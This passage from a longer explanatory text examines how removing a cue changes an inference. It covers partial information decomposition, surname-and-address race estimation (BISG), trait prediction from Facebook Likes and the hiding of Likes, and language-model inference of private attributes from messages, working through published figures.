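The three equations contain four unknown parts, so they have no unique solution. Researchers must add a definition, usually of redundancy, and they disagree about which one to choose. Williams and Beer define redundancy by taking the smaller amount of information that either cue provides about each possible answer, then averaging these minimums over the answers.

One of their examples translates into three equally common diagnoses: flu, strep throat and a cold. The doctor has perfect tests for flu and strep. Together they always identify the illness and provide 1.585 bits of information, while each alone provides 0.918. Removing either test reduces the information by 0.667 bits and lowers accuracy from 100% to 67%. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, derive the smallest and largest redundancy that keep all four parts nonnegative.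 The table gives the resulting splits for the two tests, in bits.

| Definition of redundancy | Redundant | Unique to each test | Synergistic | Cost of removing one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible ("Hi-Fi") | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Williams and Beer | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Largest possible ("MMI") | 0.92 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The definitions differ on how much of the loss is unique and how much is synergistic, but they give the same total because the three equations fix the sum of the two parts. The split is also the same under every definition when one cue is useless alone, as with the code or the dehydration reading. Such a cue has no unique or shared information, so the whole loss from removing it is synergy.

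The main early objection to Williams and Beer's definition was that it compares amounts of information but not their content. If the two cues are independent fair bits and the answer is the pair of them, the definition counts one bit as redundant, although neither cue reveals anything about the other. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) proposed a geometric alternative. Liardi and colleagues describe the requirement behind it. When the answer is the pair of cues, the redundancy should equal the mutual information between them, which is zero in this example.

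Comparing the content of cues is also difficult, as van Santen and colleagues show with the two 90% tests. Under Hi-Fi, each test has 0.211 bits of unique information because it makes its own errors. Under BROJA, another well-known definition, a cue has no unique information if someone with only the other cue could simulate it by adding random noise. The two tests have the same relationship to the infection, so the simulation doesn't even need noise, and the 0.211 bits count as synergy. Van Santen and colleagues argue that the mutual information terms alone cannot settle the question. They also note that Hi-Fi is the cautious choice for someone claiming synergy, and MMI for someone claiming that a cue has unique information.

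Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to partial information decomposition and find no consensus. Recent proofs explain why a perfect definition is unlikely. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove that no decomposition can have all three of these properties of ordinary mutual information: it is never negative, it obeys the chain rule when the answer has several components, and it does not depend on how we label the answers. Any two of the properties are compatible.

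Their proof uses two cues that are independent fair bits, and an answer that consists of the first bit and the parity of both. If we consider the first bit and then the parity, the cues share no information, because the second cue carries no information about the first bit, and the first cue adds nothing once we know the first bit. If we consider the parity first, neither cue alone carries information about it, but once we know the parity, either cue reveals the first bit, so they share one bit. The redundancy is therefore 0 or 1 bit, depending on the order in which we list the components of the same answer. Liardi and colleagues recommend choosing a definition by its purpose. Negative parts make no sense as amounts of information that somebody could transmit, but they can represent misinformation if the parts describe changes in belief.

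Three or more cues cause further problems. The number of parts rises from 4 for two cues to 18 for three and more than 5 × 10²² for eight. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) shows that the parts can add up to more than the total information. In one example, the cues are two independent bits and their parity, and the answer consists of all three. The cues provide 2 bits of information, but widely accepted requirements produce three parts of 1 bit each. In *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) conclude that new requirements cannot repair the framework, because the fault is in how it labels the parts. They construct two sets of cues with identical parts but different total information.

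These problems do not affect the loss from removing one cue from a larger set, because we can treat all the other cues as a single combined cue. The equations for two cues still apply, and the unique and synergistic parts still add up to the conditional mutual information.

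## Ancestry estimated from surname and address

Losing a cue usually matters more when there are only two or three. *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG) is a naive Bayes method that estimates a person's race or ethnicity from their surname and place of residence, and in some versions their first name. It aims to recover the category that people would choose for themselves on a census form, and US researchers and regulators use it where nobody has recorded that choice. For example, most states do not ask for race when people register to vote, so *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) uses BISG to study voting reforms in Los Angeles. In *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, Greengard and Gelman (2023) note that the method also contributed to a $98 million settlement with the lender Ally Financial over racially biased loans.

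### The formula

The US Census Bureau publishes the racial and ethnic makeup of each area, and of each surname that occurs at least 100 times. BISG combines the two:

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(group | place) / P(group)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1 across all groups. Both shares on the right already reflect the group's share of the national population, P(group), so the formula divides by it once to avoid counting it twice.

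The formula is exact if surname and place are independent within each group. A first name adds another factor, P(group | first name) / P(group), and must be independent of the other two cues within each group. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, credit this extension to a 2018 paper by Ioan Voicu, who applied it to mortgage lending. The Census Bureau did not release a table of first names by race until April 2026.

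About 10% of Americans have a surname too rare for the census table. Standard BISG software uses each group's national share for them, so the surname term cancels and the estimate depends only on their address.

### One surname in North Carolina

This example uses a person named Lee who lives in North Carolina, and treats the whole state as the place to keep things simple. The surname shares come from the 2010 census table, as reposted in NameCensus' *What are the 5,000 Most Common Last Names in the U.S.?*, and the population shares for the same year come from Greengard and Gelman. The formula gives the last column.

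| Group | US population | Surname only | State only | Both cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.637 | 0.360 | 0.653 | 0.412 |
| Black | 0.122 | 0.163 | 0.212 | 0.318 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.048 | 0.422 | 0.022 | 0.217 |
| Hispanic | 0.163 | 0.019 | 0.084 | 0.011 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Other or several | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.025 |

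The most probable group is White when both the surname and the address are used. It is still White, with a higher probability, when the surname is removed, but it changes to Asian when the address is removed instead.

The state decides the answer here, although it has less than a third of the surname's weight. The log-odds of Asian against White are −0.64, the sum of −2.59 from the base rate, 2.75 from the surname and −0.80 from the state. The surname favours Asian, so removing it only makes the answer "White" more secure. The state's weight is larger than the 0.64 margin, so removing it changes the answer. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) mentions the same surname, Lee, as one that can mislead methods that ignore base rates, because most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black.

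### Validation against self-reported data

The CFPB (2014), the US regulator of consumer lending, took BISG from a 2009 paper by Marc Elliott and colleagues. Elliott's team tested the method on 1,921,133 members of a national health plan and found a correlation of 0.76 between the estimates and the members' own answers. The team also compared efficiency, roughly the squared correlation, which indicates how much statistical power the estimates retain compared with recorded answers. BISG was 41% more efficient than the surname alone and 108% more efficient than the address alone. These figures imply that the correlation falls to about 0.64 without the address and 0.53 without the surname.

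Greengard and Gelman ran a similar comparison on 12.1 million voters in Florida and 4.5 million in North Carolina, two of the few states that record voters' race. They used the county as the place and graded the probabilities with the log score, where lower is better. The bottom row is calculated from the statewide shares and assumes base-10 logarithms, as the size of the other figures suggests.

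| Cues used | Florida | North Carolina | Western North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname and county | 0.209 | 0.201 | 0.092 |
| Surname only | 0.223 | 0.220 | 0.142 |
| County only | 0.405 | 0.322 | 0.139 |
| Neither | 0.453 | 0.349 | – |

In Florida, removing the county raises the penalty by 7%, while removing the surname nearly doubles it. In western North Carolina, removing either one raises the penalty by about the same amount. Estimates from the county alone have a low penalty there, which suggests that most residents belong to one group. A surname-only estimate does not reflect this because it uses statewide shares.

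The comparison probably overstates the value of the surname. Greengard and Gelman calculated the surname shares from the same voters they then tested, so a surname that appears only once in the file predicts that voter's ancestry perfectly. A county is also less precise than an address. In *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?*, Decter-Frain (2022) reports that ZIP codes provide most of the possible gain from location and that census blocks give the best results.

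In the newest validation of first names, Dasanaike and Imai compared the methods on two million voters from the same two states. They measured precision (the share of voters assigned to a group who belong to it) at each level of recall (the share of the group's members found). Among voters whose surnames are missing from the census table, the surname-and-address method barely beat guessing for Hispanic and Asian voters. Adding the first name improved the results substantially for every group. Among voters with a listed surname, the first name helped only modestly because the surname was already informative.

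### Who loses most from a removal

Elliott's method ranks people about equally well in every large group. *Trends in medical debt in the United States by imputed borrower race* cites concordance statistics of 0.95 for Hispanic people, 0.94 for Asian people and Pacific Islanders, and 0.93 for both Black and White people. The concordance is the probability that a random member of a group gets a higher score for that group than a random non-member does. Groups with similar concordance can still differ greatly in how much surname and address each contribute.

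According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity* (2017), more than 96% of people named Barajas are Hispanic and more than 98% of people named Xiong are Asian. But Black and White Americans share many common surnames. In the 2010 table, 66% of people named Moore are White and 28% are Black.

Suppose someone named Moore lives in a neighbourhood that is 60% Black and 30% White. The surname alone gives odds of 2.4 to 1 that this person is White rather than Black, but the surname and address together give odds of 4.4 to 1 in favour of Black, so removing the address reverses the answer. For someone named Perez in a neighbourhood that is 80% White and 10% Hispanic, the odds of being Hispanic rather than White are 9 to 1 with both cues and 19 to 1 with the surname alone. With the address alone, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of White.

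Dasanaike and Imai's data on voters whose surnames are missing from the census list allow a test of this. The researchers converted each name into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar names close together, and trained a neural network to predict racial makeup from it, which gave them estimates for the missing surnames. A second network used the full name, including first and middle names. The table compares estimates for these voters, using the census tract (a neighbourhood of a few thousand people) as the place. It gives the average error in each group's share of these voters per tract, in percentage points.

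| State and group | Address only | With estimated surname | With full name |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, Hispanic | 12.2 | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| North Carolina, Asian | 6.2 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| North Carolina, Black | 10.0 | 9.6 | 5.3 |
| North Carolina, White | 13.7 | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| Florida, Hispanic | 8.1 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Florida, Asian | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Florida, Black | 6.1 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Florida, White | 12.2 | 11.3 | 7.5 |

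Larger groups can have larger errors in percentage points, so the changes within each row are more informative than the differences between rows. In North Carolina, the surname reduces the error by 22% for Hispanic voters but only 4% for Black voters. Most of the improvement for Black voters there comes from the rest of the name. In Florida, the surname reduces the error most for Asian voters, and by about a tenth for both Black and Hispanic voters. Dasanaike and Imai trained the full-name network in four other Southern states and attribute its smaller gain for Hispanic voters in Florida to the state's larger Hispanic population.

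Using full names for voters whose surnames are unlisted lowers the error for Hispanic voters in North Carolina from 12.2 to 3.0 points. The corresponding error for the whole electorate falls only from 4.5 to 4.0, because most voters have a listed surname and their estimates do not change.

The loss also depends on the neighbourhood. In *Misclassification and bias in predictions of individual ethnicity from administrative records*, Argyle and Barber found that BISG's errors follow social and economic differences between areas. Dasanaike and Imai observed the same pattern among voters with unlisted surnames. With the address alone, errors for White voters were largest in the poorest tracts, and errors for Black and Hispanic voters were largest in the richest. Without a surname, BISG gives everyone in a tract the same probabilities, so it does worst for people who differ from most of their neighbours.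 Adding name information greatly weakened the link between errors and income.

An unlisted surname can itself be a cue, though standard BISG gives it no weight. The counts in Dasanaike and Imai's table imply that about 30% of Hispanic voters have an unlisted surname, compared with 19% of Asian, 10% of White and 8% of Black voters. (Their text gives 10 to 12% for Hispanic voters.) On the table's counts, an unlisted surname has a likelihood ratio of about 3 for Hispanic against White, the same as the muddy boots had for a dog.

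### When surname and place are not independent

The census categories are broad, and people within them cluster by national origin. Greengard and Gelman point out that Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are more likely to be Chinese. Place therefore helps predict surname even among Asian Americans, which violates the independence assumption.

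They calculated every term in the formula from the voter files, so any remaining error had to come from the assumption. BISG's statewide totals for Florida were close to the truth, with 1.9% too many Hispanic voters and 2.1% too few Black voters. The county totals were much less accurate. BISG underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and in nearly half of all counties it missed at least a quarter of them. It also underestimated the number of Asian and Pacific Islander voters in 90% of counties. Overestimates in a few other counties offset these errors in the state total.

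Greengard and Gelman's correction uses *raking*, which rescales estimates until they match known totals. Here the totals are the number of registered voters with each surname in each county and each group's share of the state's registered voters. Raking fits one multiplier for each group in the state and one for each combination of surname and county. The surname-county multiplier is the same for every group, so it cancels when a person's probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. For any one person, the correction therefore amounts to a statewide change in the base rates.

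This helps explain why raking improves group totals much more than individual estimates. When Greengard and Gelman used census tables instead of exact figures, raking reduced the average error in group sizes from 10% to 4% in Florida and from 7% to 3% in North Carolina. The log-score penalty fell only from 0.257 to 0.250 in Florida and from 0.279 to 0.276 in North Carolina.

Some individual estimates still change a lot. *all the little decisions we have to make when developing public facing software* (2025), a post about turning the correction into a software package, gives the example of a person surnamed Lee in Spokane County, Washington, where 2% of residents are Asian. Standard BISG estimates a 0.27 probability that this person is Asian and 0.62 that they are White. The corrected probabilities are 0.11 and 0.76, so the odds of Asian against White fall by a factor of three.

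Adding a first name may also violate the independence assumption, because first names and surnames are correlated within groups. Dasanaike and Imai expect this to be a particular problem among Asian Americans, whose ethnic groups have distinctive pairings of first names and surnames. Their full-name network learns from whole names, so it does not need this assumption, which may explain part of its advantage over the method that multiplies separate factors.

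### From wrong labels to measured disparities

Most users of BISG want to compare groups, for instance to see whether a lender rejects Black applicants more often than White ones. Many assign each person to the most probable group, as the medical debt study did. When Chasalow and colleagues tested this on Florida voters, it overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead produced smaller errors, understating the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

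Wrong labels also make differences between groups look smaller. For two groups in one place, Chasalow and colleagues prove that

measured gap = true gap × (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂)

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the shares of people wrongly labelled among those assigned to each group. The result assumes that the probabilities are correct and that names have no effect on the outcome once race and place are known. Suppose the true gap in rejection rates is 10 percentage points, and 15% of the people labelled Black and 5% of those labelled White belong to the other group. The measured gap is then 8 points. If dropping the first name raised these error shares to 20% and 10%, the measured gap would shrink to 7 points. If the surname went too, everyone in the same place would get the same label, and there would be no gap left to measure.

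## Traits predicted from Facebook Likes

BISG uses only two or three cues, but a Facebook profile can contain hundreds. Users add cues by pressing "Like" on pages about bands, films, brands and causes. In the early 2010s, Facebook made these Likes public by default. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used them in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013) to predict traits that many people consider private. Other researchers then asked how many Likes a user would have to hide to escape such a prediction.

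### Hundreds of weak cues

Kosinski and colleagues studied 58,466 US volunteers who used a Facebook app called myPersonality and averaged 170 Likes each. They compressed 55,814 pages into 100 components, which capture the main patterns in who likes what, and predicted yes-or-no traits from the components with *logistic regression*. Logistic regression adds up weights to get the log-odds, as naive Bayes does, but it estimates the weights jointly, so it can allow for overlap between cues.

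The concordance, a measure also used to validate BISG, was 0.93 for gender, 0.88 for sexual orientation among men, and 0.85 for whether a user was a Democrat or a Republican. It was 0.60 for whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21.

The researchers also predicted the traits of 500 users with at least 300 Likes, using random subsets of 1 to 300 of each user's Likes. Even one random Like allowed some accuracy, and each additional Like improved accuracy by less. Removing one random Like from a profile with hundreds should therefore reduce accuracy very little.

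### How many Likes a user has to hide

In *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016) tested a more deliberate kind of removal. They had data on 164,883 US users of the same app and set up 23 prediction tasks, such as whether a user is female, is single, smokes or has an IQ of at least 130. The average number of Likes per user ranged from 186 to 307 across the tasks. Chen and colleagues released a longer version of the study as a working paper in 2015 and published the final version in the journal *Big Data* in 2017.

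The researchers used the same method as Kosinski and colleagues, but converted the weights of the 100 components back into one weight per page. A user's score is the sum of the weights of the pages they like. The researchers counted the top 10% of scores as positive, because advertisers often target the highest-scoring users. For each of these users, they hid the Like with the largest weight, then the next largest, and so on until the score fell below the cutoff. Because the score is a sum, this order always finds the smallest number of Likes that must be hidden to bring it below the cutoff.

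The researchers did not refit the model after removing a Like. The model also treats a hidden Like as a page the user never liked, so it does not distinguish an unobserved cue from an absent one. The researchers considered each user separately, although in a real top 10% another user would move up whenever one dropped out.

On average, users had to hide 7.5 Likes, or about 3% of those on their profile. The table shows how much this varied. We calculated the last column from the other three.

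| Trait the model assigned | Likes to hide, all users | If the model was right | If the model was wrong | Share of users for whom it was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesbian | 3.1 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 9% |
| Gay man | 5.7 | 10.9 | 3.2 | 32% |
| Female | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 99% |
| Muslim | 11.7 | 27.8 | 2.9 | 35% |
| Single | 13.7 | 15.5 | 7.9 | 76% |
| Average of all 23 tasks | 7.5 | 9.9 | 5.6 | – |

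False inferences were easier to escape than correct ones in 20 of the 23 tasks. The 2015 working paper suggests that this is partly because people wrongly predicted to have a trait score closer to the cutoff. If a model ranks people well, most of those who have the trait score higher than those it picks out by mistake. The gap was largest for predictions that someone was Muslim. Muslims had to hide a fifth of their Likes to escape the inference, while non-Muslims had to hide about three Likes. One exception was an IQ of at least 130, which the model predicted poorly, with a concordance of 0.62. Escaping a correct inference of this trait took hiding 3.4 Likes, and escaping a false one took 7.3.

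The researchers compared these results with an artificial population in which each user had the same number of Likes, but drawn at random according to each page's popularity. In this population, users in the top 10% had to hide fewer than two Likes on average in all but three tasks, and fewer than four in every task. Real users have to hide more because their Likes are related to the trait and to one another.

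These experiments count changed decisions, not errors. In the sexual orientation task, 4.6% of the men were gay, so a rule that classes 10% of the men as gay must be wrong about more than half of those it picks. Its overall error rate works out to about 8%. If all the men it picked hid enough Likes to fall below a fixed cutoff, the model would class nobody as gay and its error rate would fall to 4.6%.

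### Larger margins under naive Bayes

The number of Likes users had to hide depends heavily on the model. The average was 5.5 with logistic regression applied directly to the Likes instead of the 100 components, and 50.6 with naive Bayes (56.8 in the 2015 version). A few tasks raise the naive Bayes average, especially gender, where users had to hide 321 Likes. But the median across the tasks was also much higher, at 25 compared with 7 for the original model.

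Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to naive Bayes double counting related Likes. The double counting matters only because it inflates the weights of some Likes more than others. If naive Bayes doubled every weight, it would also double every score and the cutoff, and users would have to hide exactly as many Likes as before.

Suppose a user likes 40 pages about one band and three unrelated pages. Each band page is twice as common among people with the trait as among people without it, which gives it a weight of about 0.7. But the same fans like all the band pages, so their combined weight should be only 2. The unrelated pages have a weight of 1.5 each, and each is independent of all the other pages given whether the user has the trait.

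A model that allows for the overlap gives this user a score of 6.5. If the cutoff is 3, the margin is 3.5, and hiding the three unrelated pages brings the score below the cutoff. Naive Bayes adds 28 for the band pages and 4.5 for the three unrelated pages, for a total of 32.5. The cutoff also rises, because other users have groups of related Likes too, but even at a cutoff of 10 the margin is 22.5. Hiding the three unrelated pages covers only a fifth of that margin, so the user also has to hide 26 band pages.

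Part of the gap arises because naive Bayes identifies different users. The average user in the gender task had 209 Likes, but those whom naive Bayes classed as female had to hide 321. Users can't hide more Likes than they have, so this group must have had unusually many. The gap is smaller when measured as a share of the user's Likes. In the working paper, users had to hide 15% of their Likes under naive Bayes and 3% under the original model.

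The working paper warns that a company could make its inferences harder to escape by switching to naive Bayes, with a small loss in predictive performance. It puts this loss at 5% on average, excluding gender. However, its figures for the 22 other tasks imply that concordance falls by about 7 percentage points, and for gender it falls from 0.92 to 0.67. A company that made this switch would keep more users in its target group, but more of them would be wrongly included.

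### Chosen and arbitrary removals

Hiding seven or eight Likes can change the prediction even when a random Like barely matters, because a few Likes can have much more weight than the rest. Suppose a user has 200 Likes, seven with a weight of 0.5 and 193 with a weight of 0.02, and the user's score is above the cutoff by a margin of 3.3. Hiding the seven strongest Likes lowers the score by 3.5, which takes it below the cutoff. The average weight is only 0.037, so a user who hid Likes at random would have to hide about 90. Hiding just one of the strongest Likes would leave 85% of the margin.

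To choose which Likes to hide, users need to know how much weight each one has in the prediction, and this is hard to guess from common sense. Kosinski and colleagues classed users as gay if their profiles said they were interested only in people of the same sex. Fewer than 5% of these users were connected with explicitly gay pages such as "Being Gay" or "No H8 Campaign", so the rest had no such Like to hide. These pages are strong cues, but because few people have them, the predictions relied mostly on popular pages that are only moderately informative, such as "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives". Some useful cues have no obvious connection with the trait. For example, liking "Curly Fries" was one of the best predictors of high intelligence.

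Platforms face the same problem when they try to remove sensitive cues for all users. In 2022, Facebook stopped letting advertisers target people by interests that point to traits such as health, race, religion or sexual orientation. *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization* (Goethals, Matz and colleagues, 2023) cites an investigation by the news organisation The Markup that found Facebook had removed the category "Hispanic Culture" but kept "Spanish Language".

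The number of Likes is also small partly because hiding them counts as a success once the user's score falls below the cutoff, even though the predicted probability of the trait may barely change. Goethals and colleagues give the example of a user they call John, whose model score for being a Republican is 0.161, just above the cutoff of 0.148. After he hides two Likes, "Conservative" and "Chick-fil-A", his score is 0.140. If we read these scores as probabilities, hiding the Likes removes him from the target group but lowers his probability of being a Republican by only about two percentage points. It is still higher than the 10% for the average user in the data.

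The effect of hiding Likes also varies from person to person. Chen and colleagues plot the predicted probability of being gay for two users as each hides one Like after another. The probability drops dramatically within ten Likes for one user but hardly changes over the same number for the other.

### New Likes restore the inference

Chen and colleagues tested whether hiding Likes works at one moment, but people keep adding new ones. Goethals and colleagues examined what happens as they do, using a larger set of 220,489 myPersonality users and six target groups: men, women, gay men, lesbians, Democrats and Republicans. They counted the top 5% of scores as positive. To avoid a positive prediction, users had to hide an average of two Likes for lesbians and up to eight for men.

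The data contained no dates, so the researchers simulated the passage of time. They set aside a random half of each user's Likes and trained the model on the other half. They then hid enough Likes to take each user below the cutoff and gradually added the half they had set aside as "new" Likes.

Most users crossed the cutoff again. Of the users who had escaped the label "male", 57.6% were still below it after 10% of the new Likes had returned, and 21.5% after all of them had. More than 80% of the users whom the model had targeted as Republicans became targets again. Users targeted as lesbians stayed hidden longer, perhaps because fewer of them really had the trait. Across the groups, users whom the model had classified correctly were more likely to cross the cutoff again than those it had classified wrongly.

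John is one of the users who returned. His score was initially above the cutoff by 0.10 in log-odds, and the two hidden Likes had a combined weight of 0.16. His profile then doubled from 88 to 175 Likes, including "Sarah Palin" and "The Tea Party Patriots", and his score with nothing hidden would have been 0.260. The cutoff had risen to 0.194 because everyone else had more Likes too. He was now above it by 0.38 in log-odds, and the two hidden Likes covered only half of that margin.

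To leave a safety margin, the researchers hid enough Likes to move users out of the top 10% instead of the top 5%. The protection lasted longer at first but still declined quickly as users added new Likes.

Hiding whole groups of related pages worked much better. The researchers sorted all pages into 50 groups according to who liked them. One group contains mainly right-wing politics, and another mainly Christian pages and bands. If a user has to hide one Like, this method also hides their other Likes in the same group, including any added later. Once all the new Likes had returned, 86.6% of the users who had escaped the label "male" were still hidden, four times as many as before. John's score stayed at 0.126, far below the cutoff. The difference between correct and false inferences almost disappeared.

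Hiding a whole group of pages has a much larger effect than hiding a few of its members, as with the near-identical cues in the clinic, but only if the groups match real patterns of behaviour. Hiding Facebook's own page categories, such as "Public Figure", gave less protection than hiding the 50 groups, even though it removed more pages on average.

The simulation probably represents people whose tastes stay the same fairly well, since it draws the old and new Likes from the same profile. Someone whose interests change might stay hidden for longer. The percentages also cover only users whom the model would have targeted at both the start and the end if they had hidden nothing.

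### Damage to other predictions

A Like can be a cue for several traits at once. According to Kosinski and colleagues, users who liked "Hello Kitty" tended to be more open to new experiences and less conscientious, and were more likely to be Democrats. Hiding such a page to avoid one inference therefore also removes a cue from other inferences, including some the user may want a platform to make so it can recommend music or news.

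Goethals and colleagues measured this side effect on predictions of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They compared the correlation between predicted and actual personality scores before and after users hid each trait. On average, hiding whole groups of pages lowered the correlation more than hiding single Likes. With both methods, the correlation fell most when users hid their gender, followed by their political orientation.

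The researchers describe the losses as fairly small in most cases, but say they cannot judge how much value users would lose as a result. Small losses are plausible because most of the profile remains visible. After John's profile had doubled to 175 Likes, he had 173 left when he hid single Likes and 149 when he hid groups. Personality predictions are also weak to begin with. In Kosinski and colleagues' study, the best of them, for openness, correlated at only 0.43 with users' test scores.

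Users who want lasting protection therefore have to give up more personalisation, but the trade seems worthwhile in this experiment. For men, hiding groups raised the share who stayed hidden by 65 percentage points. The personality results don't show whether predictions more closely related to the hidden trait would lose more accuracy. Someone who hides all their right-wing pages would presumably get worse recommendations for political news.

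### Behavioural traces in 2025 and 2026

All of these experiments used Likes from a single app, and the early ones predate the spread of large language models. More recent studies examine traces people leave without choosing to publish anything.

In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) used more than 435,000 views of Facebook ads by 891 Australian volunteers. A language model described each ad, guessed the user's traits from each browsing session and combined the results into a profile. Its guesses about party preference, employment and education were better than guesses based on census figures and at least as good as those of human judges. Unlike the model used by Kosinski and colleagues, it did not need training on users whose traits were known. Even short periods of browsing were enough for useful inferences.

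Ads are harder to hide than Likes because users do not choose which ones they see. Facebook removed sensitive targeting categories, but its delivery system still learns which people respond to which ads. Somebody who can see a user's ads, for example through a browser extension, can use these patterns to infer the user's traits without access to their Likes.

AI agents that act on a user's behalf also leave traces in the requests they send to outside services. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) examines records of these requests, using invented users with 17 attributes each. An observer who linked activity across services inferred attributes with a success rate of 32.77%, and did worse with records from individual services. Very specific identifiers were much harder to recover, with only 35 correct answers in 16,000 attempts. Keeping the services separate could therefore protect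 a user better than hiding single requests, because it removes many cues at once.

The hiding experiments also assumed that users know which model is profiling them. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) tested what happens when they do not, using posts, likes, searches and similar records from sixteen invented people. Adding decoy records halved the correct answers from the model they were designed to mislead, but this effect did not carry over to a second model. Neither did the effect of deleting records on statistical inferences. Each model has its own weights, so the best Likes to hide from one may not be the best to hide from another.

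Al Ameen also separates the information in a record from lucky guesses:

accuracy = share of answers the record supports × share of those the program reads correctly + lucky guesses

Here, lucky guesses are correct answers to questions that the record does not settle, as a share of all questions. The programs in a larger test on sixteen invented companies included four language models, and always giving the most common answer would have earned most of each program's score. Guessing accounted for an even larger share of the score in the test on people. Deleting records cannot reduce the accuracy that comes from guessing, because someone who knows only the base rates would give the same answers.

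## Private facts inferred by language models from messages

The cues in a message are scattered through ordinary sentences, unlike Facebook Likes, which a program can count one by one. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* that *Beyond Memorization* (Robin Staab and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models can infer personal attributes with high accuracy from text in which the writer never states them. Requests for these inferences look harmless, so they do not trigger the models' safety filters.

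A message has no fixed list of cues, so it is hard to test the effect of removing one. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) solves this by building messages around known cues. It contains 5,000 invented messages with 9,099 groups of two to four short phrases. Each phrase is a weak cue alone, but together the phrases in a group reveal something private about the sender. In one example, a guest reveals their diabetes to an accommodation provider without naming it, by asking for a fridge that stays cold and carbohydrates listed in grams, and by mentioning a juice box by the bed.

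### Building the groups

The researchers recorded eight attributes for each of 500 fictional senders: age, gender, nationality, education, occupation, income, relationship status and health. For every attribute that a message was going to reveal, one language model proposed eight phrases that hinted at the true value without stating it. A second model, the *verifier*, received the true value and the phrases, without the rest of the message. It reported how confident it would be in that value given the phrases.

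A confidence of 0.5 means little for gender, which anyone can guess correctly half of the time, but a lot for occupation, where a random guess is right only 9% of the time. The researchers therefore rescaled the confidence:

lift = (confidence − chance) / (1 − chance)

A lift of 0 means guessing and a lift of 1 means certainty. A cue had to have a lift above 0 and below 0.45, and a group counted as revealing if its lift was at least 0.50. The median cue had a lift of 0.24. For health, where chance is 0.14, a lift of 0.24 is a confidence of 0.35, and a revealing group needs a confidence of at least 0.57. For gender, the figures are 0.62 and 0.75.

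A group can meet these conditions without any synergy. For example, two health cues with the median lift each have a likelihood ratio of about 3.3. If they are independent given the class, together they give a confidence of 0.63, which is enough to count as revealing. Under the same assumption, two gender cues with the median lift give 0.73, just short of the threshold for gender, and a third raises it to 0.81.

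Similarly, in the diabetes example, parents may pack juice boxes and dieters count carbohydrates, but neither explanation accounts for the other two phrases. When the researchers searched for revealing pairs, they preferred cues that shared few alternative explanations.

### Removing the last cue

The search built larger groups by adding a third cue to a pair or a fourth to a trio. Comparing the verifier's confidence before and after each addition therefore shows the effect of removing that cue. The table gives the average confidence before rescaling.

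| Cue removed | Number of groups | Confidence with the cue | Confidence without it | Groups still revealing without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third of three | 2,122 | 0.763 | 0.575 | 10.3% |
| Fourth of four | 873 | 0.815 | 0.741 | 63.1% |

Removing the third cue from groups of three lowers average confidence by 19 percentage points, and about nine in ten of these groups stop being revealing. Removing the fourth cue from groups of four lowers it by 7 points, and only 37% of them stop being revealing.

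Converting the averages to odds gives likelihood ratios of about 2.4 for the third cue and 1.5 for the fourth, so being closer to certainty does not fully explain the smaller drop in confidence. With a ratio of 2.4, the fourth cue would have raised the average to about 0.87 instead of 0.815. The fourth cue may overlap more with the earlier ones, or the search may have used the stronger cues first.

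These ratios are rough because average confidence does not convert exactly into average odds. Suppose two groups have confidences of 0.5 and 0.9, and a new cue triples the odds in both. The confidences rise to 0.75 and 0.964, so the average rises from 0.70 to 0.857. Converting the two averages to odds gives a likelihood ratio of 2.6, although the true ratio is 3 in both groups.

The share of groups that stop being revealing also depends on where the researchers set the threshold. The thresholds for the eight attributes average 0.59 when expressed as confidence, and the pairs that grew into trios averaged 0.575. Many of these pairs probably missed the threshold only narrowly, so many more of them could have counted as revealing if it had been slightly lower.

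The researchers' method of selecting groups also exaggerates the effect of the last cue. Their search first extended groups that had just failed the test, then those that had passed, and it kept an extension only if the larger group passed. Both choices favour groups in which the last cue made a large difference. Earlier, the researchers had discarded any cue that revealed the attribute by itself. Real messages can contain such cues, and removing a weak cue makes little difference when a strong one remains.

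The table covers only one possible removal per group. A trio contains three pairs, and a group of four contains four trios, but each is compared only with the smaller group from which the search started. Removing a different cue might have a larger or smaller effect.

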